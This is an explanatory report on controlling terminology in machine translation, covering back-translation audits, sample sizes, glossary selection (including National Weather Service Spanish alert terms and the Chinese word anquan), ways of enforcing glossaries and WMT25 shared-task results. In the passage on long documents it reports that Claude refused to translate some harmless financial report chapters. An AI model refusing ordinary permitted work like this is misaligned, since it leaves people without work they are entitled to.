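Suppose an English policy covers intoxication in the sense of drunkenness. The system translates the term as *intoxicación*, so the Spanish policy covers poisoning. Translating it back into English gives "intoxication," and the English reader sees a perfect match. If the original policy instead covers poisoning, *intoxicación* is correct, but the back-translation is still "intoxication," and the reader sees an error that isn't there.

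Translating a text back into English can also repair an error. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, measured how often this happens in farm machinery manuals. The test planted 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages, each changing a single detail, such as "must" to "should" or "switch off" to "switch on." A small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the sentences back into English, and software checked whether each error was still visible.

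The back-translations showed 81 percent of the planted errors before the model was trained on the manufacturer's other manuals, and 65 percent afterward. For weakened obligations, the figure fell from 94 to 30 percent. The model had learned the standard wording of the English manuals and restored it. But its COMET score on the unaltered manuals rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a team choosing a system by that score would have picked the version that hid more errors.

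Oksanen also trained the same small model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. This direct check caught 91 percent of the planted errors, up from 19 percent before training. It caught 96 percent of weakened obligations but only 62 percent of changed units, though a simple rule could catch those. On unaltered text it raised an alert for 3.4 percent of passages, and a review of Finnish examples found most of these alerts were false. The planted errors were cleaner than natural ones, and all the manuals came from one manufacturer. Despite these limits, the experiment is a good reason not to use a return step trained on the documents under review.

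People also have to notice the difference the back-translation shows. Mehandru and colleagues gave 28 sentences from discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese, and asked which translations they would hand to a patient. Thirty-five physicians saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality estimation model.

One faulty translation of an antibiotic instruction carried a high clinical risk. In the back-translation group, 94 percent correctly held it back, compared with 53 percent in the quality estimation group. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91 and 37 percent. For a warning to avoid certain painkillers, only 31 and 23 percent decided correctly.

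Across all the sentences, the quality estimation group did better on a measure that combined accuracy and confidence. It was better at accepting good translations, while the back-translation group was better at rejecting bad ones. Rejecting bad translations usually matters more in a safety audit, as long as the team has time to review the false alarms. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate clinical risk, the quality estimation model labeled two as consistent with the source. The model dates from 2021, and newer ones may do better.

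Ki and colleagues also tested four kinds of help for their English-speaking participants, who could barely tell bad Spanish health guidance from good. The last column shows how often participants changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the help.

| Help | Correct decisions | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about the content | 77% | 8% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% |
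| Written explanation from a language model | 69% | 13% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 65% | 10% |

The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The highlights did not significantly improve decisions, probably because they marked words that the participants could not read.

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes the automatic method that produced the questions. A language model lists facts from the source sentence and writes questions about them. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation, and a difference between the answers suggests an error. For the doctor's instruction to "hold the kidney medicine," a question might be whether the patient should take the medicine now. The answer is "no" from the source and "yes" from a back-translation that reads "keep taking the medicine."

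The researchers simulated decisions to accept or reject biomedical translations that contained natural errors. AskQE's decisions matched those based on professional annotations 76 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a score that compares the source with its back-translation and 61 to 64 percent for xCOMET. However, AskQE reached only 64 percent with a second method of comparing its answers, so its advantage depends on which method a team uses.

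AskQE also shares a weakness of back-translation: it cannot detect an error that the return step has repaired. Its developers assumed that a good translation system was unlikely to hide errors, but Oksanen's results show that a specially trained one can. The questions may also miss the decisive term, a risk that a team can reduce by writing its own question for each critical term in its glossary.

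### How many occurrences a reviewer has to check

A reviewer who knows both languages and the field is the most expensive check and the best available standard. If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample, the true error rate could still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p and the n sampled occurrences are independent. The probability that all of them are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the rate:

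p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Twenty occurrences without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 14 percent. A hundred lower the upper bound to about 3 percent, and 300 lower it to about 1 percent. A single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6 percent.

The bound applies only to the kind of text that the team sampled. Suppose the team checks 300 occurrences, spread evenly over 30 terms, and finds no errors. The average error rate across those terms is probably below 1 percent, but each term has only ten occurrences, so its own rate could be as high as 26 percent. A random sample can also miss a rare term. If the layer always mistranslates a term that accounts for 0.3 percent of occurrences, a sample of 300 has about a 40 percent chance of missing it. The team should therefore draw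 a separate sample for each critical term.

Each language needs its own sample, since a system that handles a term well in Spanish may fail in Somali. A new version of the system can choose different words, so old results do not carry over. The team can keep its test sentences, run them through each new version and ask the reviewer to look only at translations that have changed.

Term occurrences from the same document or template are not independent, because a system tends to repeat its errors. Technical documents contain a lot of repeated text. In Oksanen's two test manuals, 69 and 42 percent of the passages appeared word for word in the training manuals.

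Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, where m is the number of occurrences per document and r is the correlation between them:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the 300 occurrences come from ten documents, 30 from each, with a within-document correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 19, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to roughly 14 percent. The formula is only approximate here, and the team rarely knows the correlation in advance. It is safer to remove duplicate sentences and take one or two occurrences from each of many documents, including some with unusual wording.

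The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer catches only 80 percent of them, 300 occurrences in which the reviewer found no errors give a bound of about 1.25 percent. A second reviewer can check part of the sample to show how closely the two agree on what counts as an error.

At 300 checks per term in each language, twenty terms in six languages would need 36,000 checks, which few teams have the capacity for. They can reserve the full sample for the terms whose mistranslation would do the most harm. For the others, a reviewer can read through the list of different translations that the consistency check produced. This is a quick way to find a term that the layer gets wrong every time, but it does not give an error rate.

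## Choosing the terms and settling their translations

A team has to choose which terms to control and then approve a translation for each. It first needs a list of candidate terms, which can come from specialists, a language model or editors' past corrections.

### Finding candidate terms

Specialists know which distinctions matter in their field, but their time is expensive. They may also overlook ordinary words that are critical in context, such as "hold", which in a doctor's instruction can mean to stop taking a medicine.

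A language model can produce a long list of terms cheaply. Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, tested five models on English sentences from mathematics, physics and computer science. The models received each sentence with its Turkish translation and the paragraph it came from, and had to mark every technical term in both languages. Precision is the share of the marked text that belonged to a term, recall is the share of the term text that the model marked, and F1 combines the two.

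| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Human annotators | not reported | not reported | 0.83 |

Recall matters more than precision when a person reviews the list, because the reviewer can delete false terms but cannot see missing ones. In a text with 100 terms, GPT-5.2 would find roughly 92 and add about 20 false ones. Llama 4 Scout would find 51 and add about 70 false ones.

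GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than the human annotators, and people disagree about what counts as a term. Three annotators marked each sentence, and all three agreed on only 5,845 of the 10,157 terms in the final collection. The 9,900 annotations took about four minutes each, or some 660 hours in total, so a model's first draft could save a lot of work.

In their prompt, the researchers asked for specialized scientific words, which are typically nouns. A team that reuses the prompt on a content policy would probably get the names of substances and miss "must not," so the team should also ask for words that forbid, permit or limit something.

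Annotators found faults in the reference glossary too. Their comments led to 294 proposed changes, which covered 214 missing synonyms, 37 typos and 43 possible or definite errors. An existing glossary is a good source of candidates, but someone has to check its translations before the team approves them.

Where bilingual staff already correct machine translations, their edits show which terms the system gets wrong. When the US National Weather Service began its Spanish program, forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, corrected machine-translated hurricane bulletins for nine months, and the translation system learned from their edits. Terminologists at Lilt, which supplies the system, then searched the corrected translations for specialized terms by counting how often words and phrases occurred and comparing them with dictionaries and international term databases (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and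 colleagues, 2025, *From Binary to Bilingual*).

Edits also reflect their editors' habits. The San Juan forecasters had long translated "thunderstorm" as *tronada*. The team learned from bilingual staff of other backgrounds that Cubans and Mexicans, for example, did not recognize the word, so it switched to *tormenta eléctrica* or simply *tormenta*. Lilt's linguists also removed more than 9,000 instances of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar problems from about 44,000 of San Juan's sentences.

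A high score measured against such edits can hide the same problem. By 2023 the system predicted the San Juan forecasters' wording with 99 percent accuracy on two kinds of bulletin. That measure would have counted *tronada* as correct as long as the forecasters used it. Lilt also does not calculate this accuracy for translations issued without human editing, which most need checking.

### Ranking the candidates

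A simple way to rank terms is to estimate the harm that each one causes in a given period:

expected harm = occurrences × error rate × cost of one error

Suppose a team translates English safety rules, test prompts and tool descriptions into Spanish. The numbers below are invented. A severity score of 1 means someone notices the error and fixes it at once, and 100 means the error could seriously injure a person.

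| English term | Wrong translation | Occurrences per month | Error rate | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intoxication" (drunkenness) | *intoxicación*, "poisoning" | 400 | 20% | 10 | 800 |
| "must not" | *no tiene que*, "does not have to" | 1,500 | 1% | 50 | 750 |
| "ice" (methamphetamine) | *hielo*, frozen water | 30 | 90% | 20 | 540 |
| "teaspoon" | *cucharada*, "tablespoon" | 60 | 2% | 100 | 120 |
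| "user_id" (a tool parameter) | *id_usuario* | 500 | 10% | 1 | 50 |

Sorting the terms by frequency alone would put the tool parameter second, although a wrong parameter name makes the tool call fail immediately. Sorting by error rate would put "must not" last, but the phrase is common and mistranslating it turns a ban into an option.

Raising the estimated cost of "must not" from 50 to 60 would move it to first place in the ranking. Nobody can estimate such costs that precisely, so the team should treat the first three terms as equally urgent.

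The error rates are also uncertain, especially for rare terms. If the 2 percent for "teaspoon" comes from one error in 50 checks, the 95 percent upper bound is about 9 percent. At that rate, its expected harm would be about 550, the same as for "ice." Mistaking a teaspoon for a tablespoon triples a dose, so a careful team would control this term whatever its score.

In some documents, the number of times a term occurs is a poor measure of how much harm a mistranslation could do. A prohibition that appears once in a system prompt may govern every conversation, while a mistranslated category that appears 15 times in one policy may mislead a reviewer only once. In these cases the team should count the decisions that depend on the term.

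### Terms to look for

Hazard and substance names are the obvious terms to include. *How the NWS is Training Artificial Intelligence to Address Language Accessibility Gaps* (Bozeman, 2024) lists mistakes that the weather service's system made in Chinese. "Tornado warning" became "torpedo warning," which would puzzle any reader. "Waterspout" became "tornado," a more dangerous error because it makes sense in a weather forecast.

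A glossary entry for slang with a harmful meaning has to state the context in which that meaning applies. An entry that always translated "ice" as methamphetamine would ruin first-aid advice about a sprained ankle. Someone has to update these entries as usage changes, and regional slang may need separate entries for each country.

Legal and policy categories often look simpler than they are. A Chinese standard for generative AI services has rules on training data from *jingwai* (境外) sources. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, translates the term as "foreign." A footnote explains that the Chinese term means outside the borders of mainland China and so includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An English reader who sees the rule without the footnote could wrongly classify data from Hong Kong as domestic.

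Words of obligation and permission need fixed translations because they are frequent and short. In the same translation, providers "shall" filter all training data but "should" store safety annotations separately. A system that used the two words interchangeably would remove the distinction between a requirement and a recommendation.

Errors in units and number words can change a quantity without making the sentence sound wrong. The English "billion" is a thousand million, while the Spanish *billón* traditionally means a million million. The glossary should specify whether to convert units or leave them unchanged. Software can then compare the quantities in the source and the translation.

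Names of tools, parameters and files usually have to stay exactly as they are, so the simplest glossary entry gives the original string as its own translation. Such strings can also distort quality scores. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues found that three of the five scores they tried came out too low when a text contained names and numbers that should not change.

### Terms without an exact equivalent

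The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security." In English writing about AI, "safety" usually suggests accidents and unintended behavior, while "security" suggests protection against attackers. A translator into English has to choose one of these words, even where the Chinese author did not choose between the two meanings.

The issuers gave the generative AI standard the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service." CSET calls it "Basic Safety Requirements" because the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. But CSET's translation uses "security audits" for checks of software code and, in one place, "safety and security risks."

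This flexibility produces readable English but makes documents harder to connect. For example, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a translation of the draft of a companion standard on the data used to train models. Its title includes "Safety Specifications," while the 2026 translation refers to the finished standard as "Security Specifications." The same translation company and editor worked on both translations. Someone searching for one title could easily miss the other.

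Other translators have chosen "security." The newsletter AI Safety in China described the same group of standards as China's first national standards on "AI security." DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), of an earlier Chinese white paper, used "security" in a passage that traces worries about AI back to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Most English-speaking researchers would call those safety worries.

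Readers may draw political conclusions from the choice. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, published in both Chinese and English. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as an example of imagined agreement between China and the West. It quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." It also reports a more favorable reading by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that the ambiguous term has begun to include international concerns, such as existential risk.

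The word alone cannot settle that disagreement. The generative AI standard is aimed at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it requires providers to reject data sources in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." It also requires checks for hidden backdoors in models. An English reader has to read these requirements to learn what *anquan* covers, because neither "safety" nor "security" in the title would convey it.

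A glossary entry for such a word should include both approved translations, an example, and guidance on when to use each translation and when to print the original term beside it. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* has a helpful format, with a preferred translation, alternatives, notes and the date of the last change. Some entries are marked as tentative so that users know not to treat them as settled.

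### When the approved translation misleads

An official translation can also mislead readers. The US National Weather Service issues a "watch" when dangerous weather is possible and a "warning" when it is happening or about to happen. An "advisory" covers less serious conditions. At the time of a 2022 study, the Spanish terms were *vigilancia* for a watch, *aviso* for a warning and *advertencia* for an advisory.

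That study, *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (2022), surveyed 1,550 English speakers and 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States. The Spanish speakers consistently rated *aviso* as less urgent than many alternatives. They rated *advertencia*, the name of the mildest alert, as more urgent than either *aviso* or *vigilancia*.

According to NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, *emergencia*, *amenaza* (threat) and *alerta* conveyed the most urgency. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who worked on both the survey and the translation program, said *aviso* was a literal translation of "warning" but sounded more like advice from a parent. The researchers recommended *alerta* for a warning and *vigilancia* for a watch. *Vigilancia* is less urgent, which suits a watch because people need to stay alert rather than take cover.

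Spanish speakers also understood the system less well. Meteorological Technology International's *Social science study identifies Spanish terminology improvements for tornado warnings* reports that 66 percent of English speakers chose the correct meaning of a tornado watch, compared with 38 percent of Spanish speakers. Some of that gap may reflect Spanish speakers' lesser experience with American weather alerts. The urgency ratings are stronger evidence about the words because they compare Spanish terms among Spanish speakers, but they do not show how people would act on a full warning with instructions.

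An ordinary audit would have missed this problem. *Aviso* was on the approved list, so term accuracy would have been perfect, and a back-translation could easily have produced "warning." Even a bilingual meteorologist might have accepted it as the official term. A team can look for such problems by asking people who read only the target language to rank related terms by urgency and say what they would do after reading each one.

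Replacing a familiar term has drawbacks too. In *Translating Watches and Warnings*, a meteorologist at the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision complained that stations used *aviso*, *alerta* or *advertencia* for the same warning. If the weather service changed its term but broadcasters did not, viewers could mistake one storm warning for two different alerts.

Lilt's terminologists also drew on the weather service's existing English-Spanish glossary, so much of the automatic system's vocabulary came from it. Bozeman reports that even after training on these terms, the system occasionally translated "watch" as *reloj*, a wristwatch. A glossary can correct that error, but it will also keep *aviso* in the translations as long as that remains the approved term.

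In April 2026, the web page of the National Weather Service's office in Mobile, Alabama, still used *aviso* for tornado and flash flood warnings but *advertencia* for ordinary flood warnings and red flag warnings, which concern fire weather. If readers understand these words as the survey participants did, an ordinary flood warning sounds more urgent than a tornado warning. The page is a menu of alerts, not the translation system's term list, so the automatic translations may differ.

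The program's automatic checks cannot measure urgency either. They score back-translations from a second system that has no training on weather terms. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of "Tropical Weather Outlook." The Spanish output was identical to the preferred human translation, but its back-translation scored 0.723 on COMET. The French output differed from the human translation and scored 0.942. A team that used this score to choose between translations could reject an approved term in favor of one whose back-translation scores higher.

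Keeping a glossary useful also requires an active contract with the translation vendor. *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*, from PBS News, reported that the agency's contract with Lilt expired on April 1, 2025, and that it suspended automatic translation. Later that month, Newsday (2025) reported that the agency had reinstated the contract and would resume translations by April 28. The new agreement cut funding by 40 percent and limited the agency's ability to update its translation models, according to congressional auditors' findings reported by MeriTalk. Those limits could delay corrections even when research has identified a better term.

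The program has nevertheless expanded. The National Hurricane Center has officially issued automatic Spanish translations since the 2025 season. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, report 31 participating offices and up to 12 languages, while MeriTalk reported 36 offices and five languages in January 2026. In August 2026, the National Weather Service's *About NWS Product Translations* still described the translation website as experimental. The site shows the English text beside the translation and has pop-up notes with definitions and regional alternatives. Readers could learn from these notes that *aviso* means immediate danger, but only if they open them.

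The agency cannot control how other systems translate its terms. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a Spanish message on Facebook with the correct term for "storm surge," *marejada ciclónica*. Facebook automatically translated the post for English-speaking users and rendered the term as "cyclonic dizziness."

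## Making the translation system use the glossary

Some methods force the glossary's approved word into the output, while others only make it more likely. A forced word can be wrong in its context, but with the other methods the system may still use its usual word.

Suppose a chatbot operator translates the rule "Never tell intoxicated users that they can drive" into Spanish. Without the glossary, the translation system may write *usuarios intoxicados*, which Spanish readers would normally take to mean poisoned users. The operator's glossary translates "intoxicated" as *ebrio*, "drunk." The correct sentence uses the plural of *ebrio*: *Nunca les digas a los usuarios ebrios que pueden conducir*.

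Every method depends on software that finds "intoxicated" in the source and looks up its translation. Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues point out that studies often neglect this step and assume that the right terms are already known. In a real pipeline, a term that the search misses is translated without the glossary, and a false match puts the wrong word into the translation.

### Forcing the word into the output

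A placeholder is a code that stands in for a term during translation. For example, the program sends the system "Never tell X1 users that they can drive," receives *Nunca les digas a los usuarios X1 que pueden conducir*, and replaces the code with the approved word, *ebrio*. This produces *usuarios ebrio*, with a singular adjective after a plural noun. A Spanish reader would still understand it, but in a language such as Finnish or Polish, where word endings show who does what to whom, a wrong form can change the meaning.

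If the placeholder code is still present after translation, the approved word is certain to appear. The system may drop or repeat the code, but a program can detect either error by counting the codes. A less visible problem is that the system translates the rest of the sentence without the word that the code stands for. Placeholders therefore work best for strings that must never change, such as the tool parameter "user_id".

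Constrained decoding works inside the translation system, so the team needs access to the model. The simplest version prevents the system from ending the sentence until *ebrio* appears. If the model gives the word a very low probability, it may keep generating other words forever. A better version, constrained beam search, keeps many partial translations and groups them by how much of the required wording they contain. It tries the word at each position and picks the most probable complete sentence that includes it. Keeping so many partial translations takes more computing power.

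Forcing the system to use a glossary word guarantees that the word appears, but not that it appears in the right place. The system could write *Nunca les digas a los usuarios intoxicados que pueden conducir ebrio*, roughly "Never tell poisoned users that they can drive drunk." A search for *ebrio* would count that as a success. The method can also produce the wrong ending, unless the program accepts every form of the word.

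Neither method checks which sense of a word the source text uses. In "Call an ambulance for workers intoxicated by carbon monoxide," *intoxicados* is the right translation, but both methods would use the glossary's term for "drunk" instead.

Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues found that, for English-Finnish translation, methods that leave the system some choice did better than constrained beam search, which forces specific words into the output. The gap may be smaller with a well-edited glossary than with the long termbank entries they used.

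### Suggesting the word to the system

Changing the source text is one way to influence a system without retraining it. The program translates *ebrio* back into English, gets "drunk," and submits "Never tell drunk users that they can drive" for translation. In the version that Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues describe, the program makes the swap only if the translation model assigns *ebrio* a higher probability as a translation of "drunk" than of "intoxicated." This check ignores the rest of the sentence, so the program could make the same swap in the carbon monoxide example. An author who controls the source can write "drunk" from the start.

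To train a model to use inline tags, developers take ordinary translation pairs and insert the target word into the source sentence between tags. They can add *ebrio* after "intoxicated" or replace the English word with it. Replacement has a stronger effect because it removes the word that would lead the model to *intoxicado*. If the tags contain dictionary forms while the translations contain inflected ones, the model also learns to turn *ebrio* into *ebrios*. Even after this training, the model can still use a different word from the one in the tags.

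With a general language model, the team can put the glossary entry in the prompt, for example: "Translate 'intoxicated' as 'ebrio' where it means drunk, in whatever form the grammar requires." This needs no training and usually produces the correct plural. The condition "where it means drunk" can also help the model translate the carbon monoxide sentence differently. However, the model may still write *intoxicados*. It may also leave out the adjective, and the translated rule would then forbid the chatbot from telling any user that they can drive. A search for forms of *ebrio* would catch both errors, but it would not catch a form of *ebrio* in the wrong place.

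### Training a model to follow glossaries

Developers can also reward a model for using the approved terms. The model translates a training sentence several times, a program scores each version, and training makes high-scoring versions more likely. If the program only checked for *ebrio*, the sentence about driving drunk would get the highest score. Developers usually add a score for overall quality, but that score can miss a single wrong word.

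*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere uses pairs of translations instead. A language model takes an existing translation and replaces some names and terms with equally valid alternatives. Cohere lists these alternatives in the glossary and trains the translation model to prefer the rewritten version. Because the two versions differ only in those words, the model learns to follow the glossary rather than a general preference about style.

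A model could do well on such pairs by copying every entry into its output. To discourage this, the developers gave half of the glossaries extra entries for related words that did not occur in the text. A team that trains its own model should do the same, since an organization's glossary always contains many entries that are irrelevant to a given page.

Training examples are most useful when the glossary's term differs from the one the model would choose. If the model would have written the glossary's term anyway, such as *ebrios*, it can get the example right without using the glossary. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) had an earlier version of their model translate the training texts without a glossary. They kept only the texts in which it got at least one term wrong, which removed nearly half of the collection.

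To test the idea, they trained the model repeatedly, keeping the number of glossary examples the same and changing only the share of hard ones. On a set of software sentences, the model used the approved term 78.7 percent of the time when trained with no hard examples and 89.9 percent when trained with only hard ones. Making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71 percent of that gain. The glossary examples contained no Russian, yet Russian improved the most, by 15.7 points, so the model had evidently learned to consult a glossary and not just memorized terms.

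### Correcting the draft in a second pass

A second model can edit the draft using the source and the glossary, for example by changing *intoxicados* to *ebrios*. In *It Takes Two*, Jaswal (2025) used GPT-4o to edit the output of a dedicated translation system trained to use glossary terms. Translations were consistently better when GPT-4o could adapt the terms to the context than when it had to enforce them strictly.

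An editing pass can also remove approved terms. Cohere's model has an optional mode in which it marks and corrects errors in its own draft. This mode raised the model's general quality score from 83.6 to 84.4 but lowered its terminology score from 89.7 to 87.9. Liao and Melero found that their editing step deleted repeated terms or replaced the prescribed wording to make a text read better. They now accept an edit only if it raises the quality score without lowering the document's term accuracy. Any pipeline with an editing pass should repeat the term check after the last edit.

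Gebeşce and colleagues tested whether models can correct a term when an expert has already suggested the answer. Each model received an English sentence, its Turkish translation, the location of each term to correct and, in most cases, a hint. It had to return each term with the right Turkish suffixes. In one example from the instructions, the hint for "TCP three-way handshake" ended in *tokalaşma*, but the sentence needed *tokalaşmasını*.

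GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the expected answer 40 percent of the time, and Llama 4 Scout 24 percent. The scoring was strict, and even human annotators reached only 60 percent. A single different suffix counted as a failure, and some hints were incomplete. But the organizers found that the models failed mostly by going back to familiar terms despite the hint, which is what a glossary is meant to prevent.

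In another part of the task, systems had to correct whole sentences with the help of a Turkish glossary. One pipeline imposed the retrieved terms as hard constraints and scored 36.4 BLEU. Another had the model reason about which entries to apply and scored 58.3. The hard constraints may have lowered the first score, but probably by less than the organizers suggest. They attribute the difference to the constraints on the grounds that both teams used Llama 4 Scout, but they also describe the first pipeline as using Mistral Large for this part. A third team's Mistral Large system scored 49.3.

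The best BLEU score, 70.3, came from a small four-billion-parameter model that one team had trained for the task. GPT-5.2 scored 64.8 without such training. However, BLEU compares whole sentences, so a system can also score well by leaving most of the draft unchanged.

### The WMT25 terminology task

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a task in which teams translate the same texts with the same glossaries. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. Thirteen teams entered 20 systems for translating single sentences, and four teams entered systems for translating long documents.

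The sentences came from SAP's online help pages, with 500 test sentences each for translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian. Every sentence had its own small glossary, usually of one or two entries. Each team translated the sentences in three modes:

1. **No terms.** The system received only the text.
2. **Proper terms.** It also received the glossary entries for that text.
3. **Random terms.** It received the same number of ordinary words from the sentence, with their translations.

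The organizers took the random words' translations from the human reference translation, so a system in this mode had some help with the sentence but none with its terms. If proper terms improved a translation no more than random words did, the benefit would have come from having part of the reference.

In the table below, term accuracy is always measured against the proper terms, whichever glossary the system received. The figures for the mode without terms come from Di Rosa (2026), *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization*. Quality is the chrF++ score, which measures overlap with the human translation.

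| System | Proper terms | Random terms | No terms | Quality, proper terms | Quality, no terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | 99.3% | 42.7% | 36.9% | 61.7 | 55.0 |
| o3-term-guide | 99.1% | 49.2% | 44.4% | 71.0 | 63.6 |
| DuTerm (Jaswal's system) | 98.2% | 46.6% | 42.9% | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| MeGuMa | 97.4% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| Erlendur | 92.9% | 44.4% | 42.3% | 69.3 | 62.6 |
| Command A | 79.9% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 65.9 | 60.7 |

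The o3-term-guide system apparently did little more than give OpenAI's o3 model the glossary as written instructions. Laniqo was slightly more accurate on terms but scored more than nine points lower on quality. Laniqo's developers replaced the English terms with their translations in the prompt, generated 100 versions of each sentence, and selected one by combining term accuracy and quality scores. The organizers suspect that selecting this way favors terms at the expense of the rest of the sentence.

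For most systems, though, term accuracy and quality rose together. Much of the quality gain had nothing to do with terms. The o3 system's quality score rose by 7.4 points with proper terms and by 4.5 points with random words. Only the stronger systems clearly gained more from proper terms than from random words.

Some systems used glossaries poorly. A Spanish system based on MarianMT, an open translation model, got 48.8 percent of terms right without a glossary but only 17.5 percent when its developers forced it to use the glossary terms. *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) reports that training small language models improved their term matches by more than ten points over the baseline, but they still reached only about 70 percent in the official results. GPT-4.1-nano, the organizers' inexpensive baseline, reached 90.7 percent with a prompt alone.

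The figures for one system, BIT, look like a mistake. Its developers trained it with a reward for term accuracy, and it reached 97.0 percent with proper terms and 96.7 percent with no terms. Its German and Russian quality scores were also identical in the random mode and the mode without terms. The team probably submitted translations made with the proper glossary for the other modes too, but the organizers do not explain the figures.

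The figures of 37 to 49 percent without proper terms come from sentences in Berger and colleagues' collection of corrected machine errors, so they are not error rates for ordinary text. A mismatch may also be a valid synonym. These sentences are a good test of whether a system follows a glossary when it would otherwise choose a different term, but they exaggerate how often a system needs one.

The 97 to 99 percent with proper terms was measured on sentences in which the organizers had already found the terms and supplied the right translation for the context. A live pipeline has to do both itself. The results show that good systems will use the translations they are given, but someone still has to make sure those translations are right.

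### Long documents and steady mistakes

The documents in the WMT25 task were chapters from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports, cut to about 2,000 English words. Systems translated some from English into Traditional Chinese and others in the opposite direction. Each chapter came with a glossary for the whole report, which had up to 1,000 entries, so many did not apply to that chapter. GPT-4.1 extracted the terms, and two of the organizers checked them.

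| System | Proper terms, average | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | Random terms, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 83.6% | 78.9% | 88.3% | 58.8% |
| MeGuMa | 79.5% | 96.6% | 62.4% | 47.7% |
| Erlendur | 78.7% | 85.4% | 71.9% | 64.9% |
| STITCH | 72.8% | 70.9% | 74.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (baseline) | 54.7% | 51.6% | 57.9% | 43.8% |

The baseline fell from 90.7 percent on sentences to 54.7 percent on documents, with the text and its entire glossary in one prompt. The documents differed from the sentences in subject and languages as well as length. Command A did slightly better on documents than on sentences. MeGuMa's results differed by 34 points between the two translation directions, so an average would mislead a team that translates in only one of them.

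Document scoring also requires the approved translation to appear as many times as the term occurs in the source. A translator who writes "it" instead of repeating "the Exchange Fund" loses credit even if the sentence is good, so an accuracy of 80 percent does not mean that one term in five is wrong.

Erlendur's developers had to replace Claude 3.5 with GPT-4.1 for the documents because Claude refused to translate some of them. A pipeline that uses a language model needs a check for refusals, even for harmless text such as financial reports.

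Semenov and colleagues also measured term consistency. With proper terms, systems translated a term the same way 81 to 92 percent of the time, and the figures hardly changed in the other modes. The o3 system was slightly more consistent without a glossary (89.5 percent) than with one (87.7 percent). Terms that occur only once count as perfectly consistent, which may raise these figures.

The results changed when the organizers counted only agreement with the glossary's own translation. On this measure, systems scored between 0.5 and 0.8 with proper terms and between 0.2 and 0.4 without them. In the chatbot example, agreement would mean writing *intoxicado* in nearly every sentence.

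Translating whole documents may even make an early mistake more likely to be repeated. The organizers got nearly the same consistency scores whether they compared each translation of a term with the first one in the text or with the most frequent one. This suggests that the first choice usually becomes the most frequent, perhaps because a model copies what it has already written. If so, getting a term right near the start of a document matters more than getting it right near the end.

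### AIDAterm and the limits of the sentence test

Di Rosa's AIDAterm, a commercial pipeline from the translation technology company DATAmundi.ai, reached 99.4 percent on the WMT25 sentences. It uses four language model steps, all of which receive the glossary. The first analyzes the subject and audience, the second translates, the third corrects the draft, and the fourth reviews the result. The translation step uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the others use OpenAI models, since a model from a different company may catch errors that the translation model tends to make.

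Di Rosa tried six versions of the pipeline, all with proper terms:

| Version | Term accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic pipeline | 93.9% |
| Basic pipeline with sterner instructions to use the terms | 97.5% |
| Sterner instructions and a reviewer set to reason at length | 99.4% |
| Basic pipeline without the analysis step | 95.1% |
| Basic pipeline with older models | 98.4% |
| Basic pipeline with one combined glossary per batch of sentences | 71.5% |

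In the last row, accuracy fell by 22 points even though the combined glossary contained only entries that applied to the batch. Di Rosa suspects that the models removed duplicates and conflicting entries from the list, and so lost terms that other sentences needed. Keeping each sentence's entries attached to that sentence avoids the problem.

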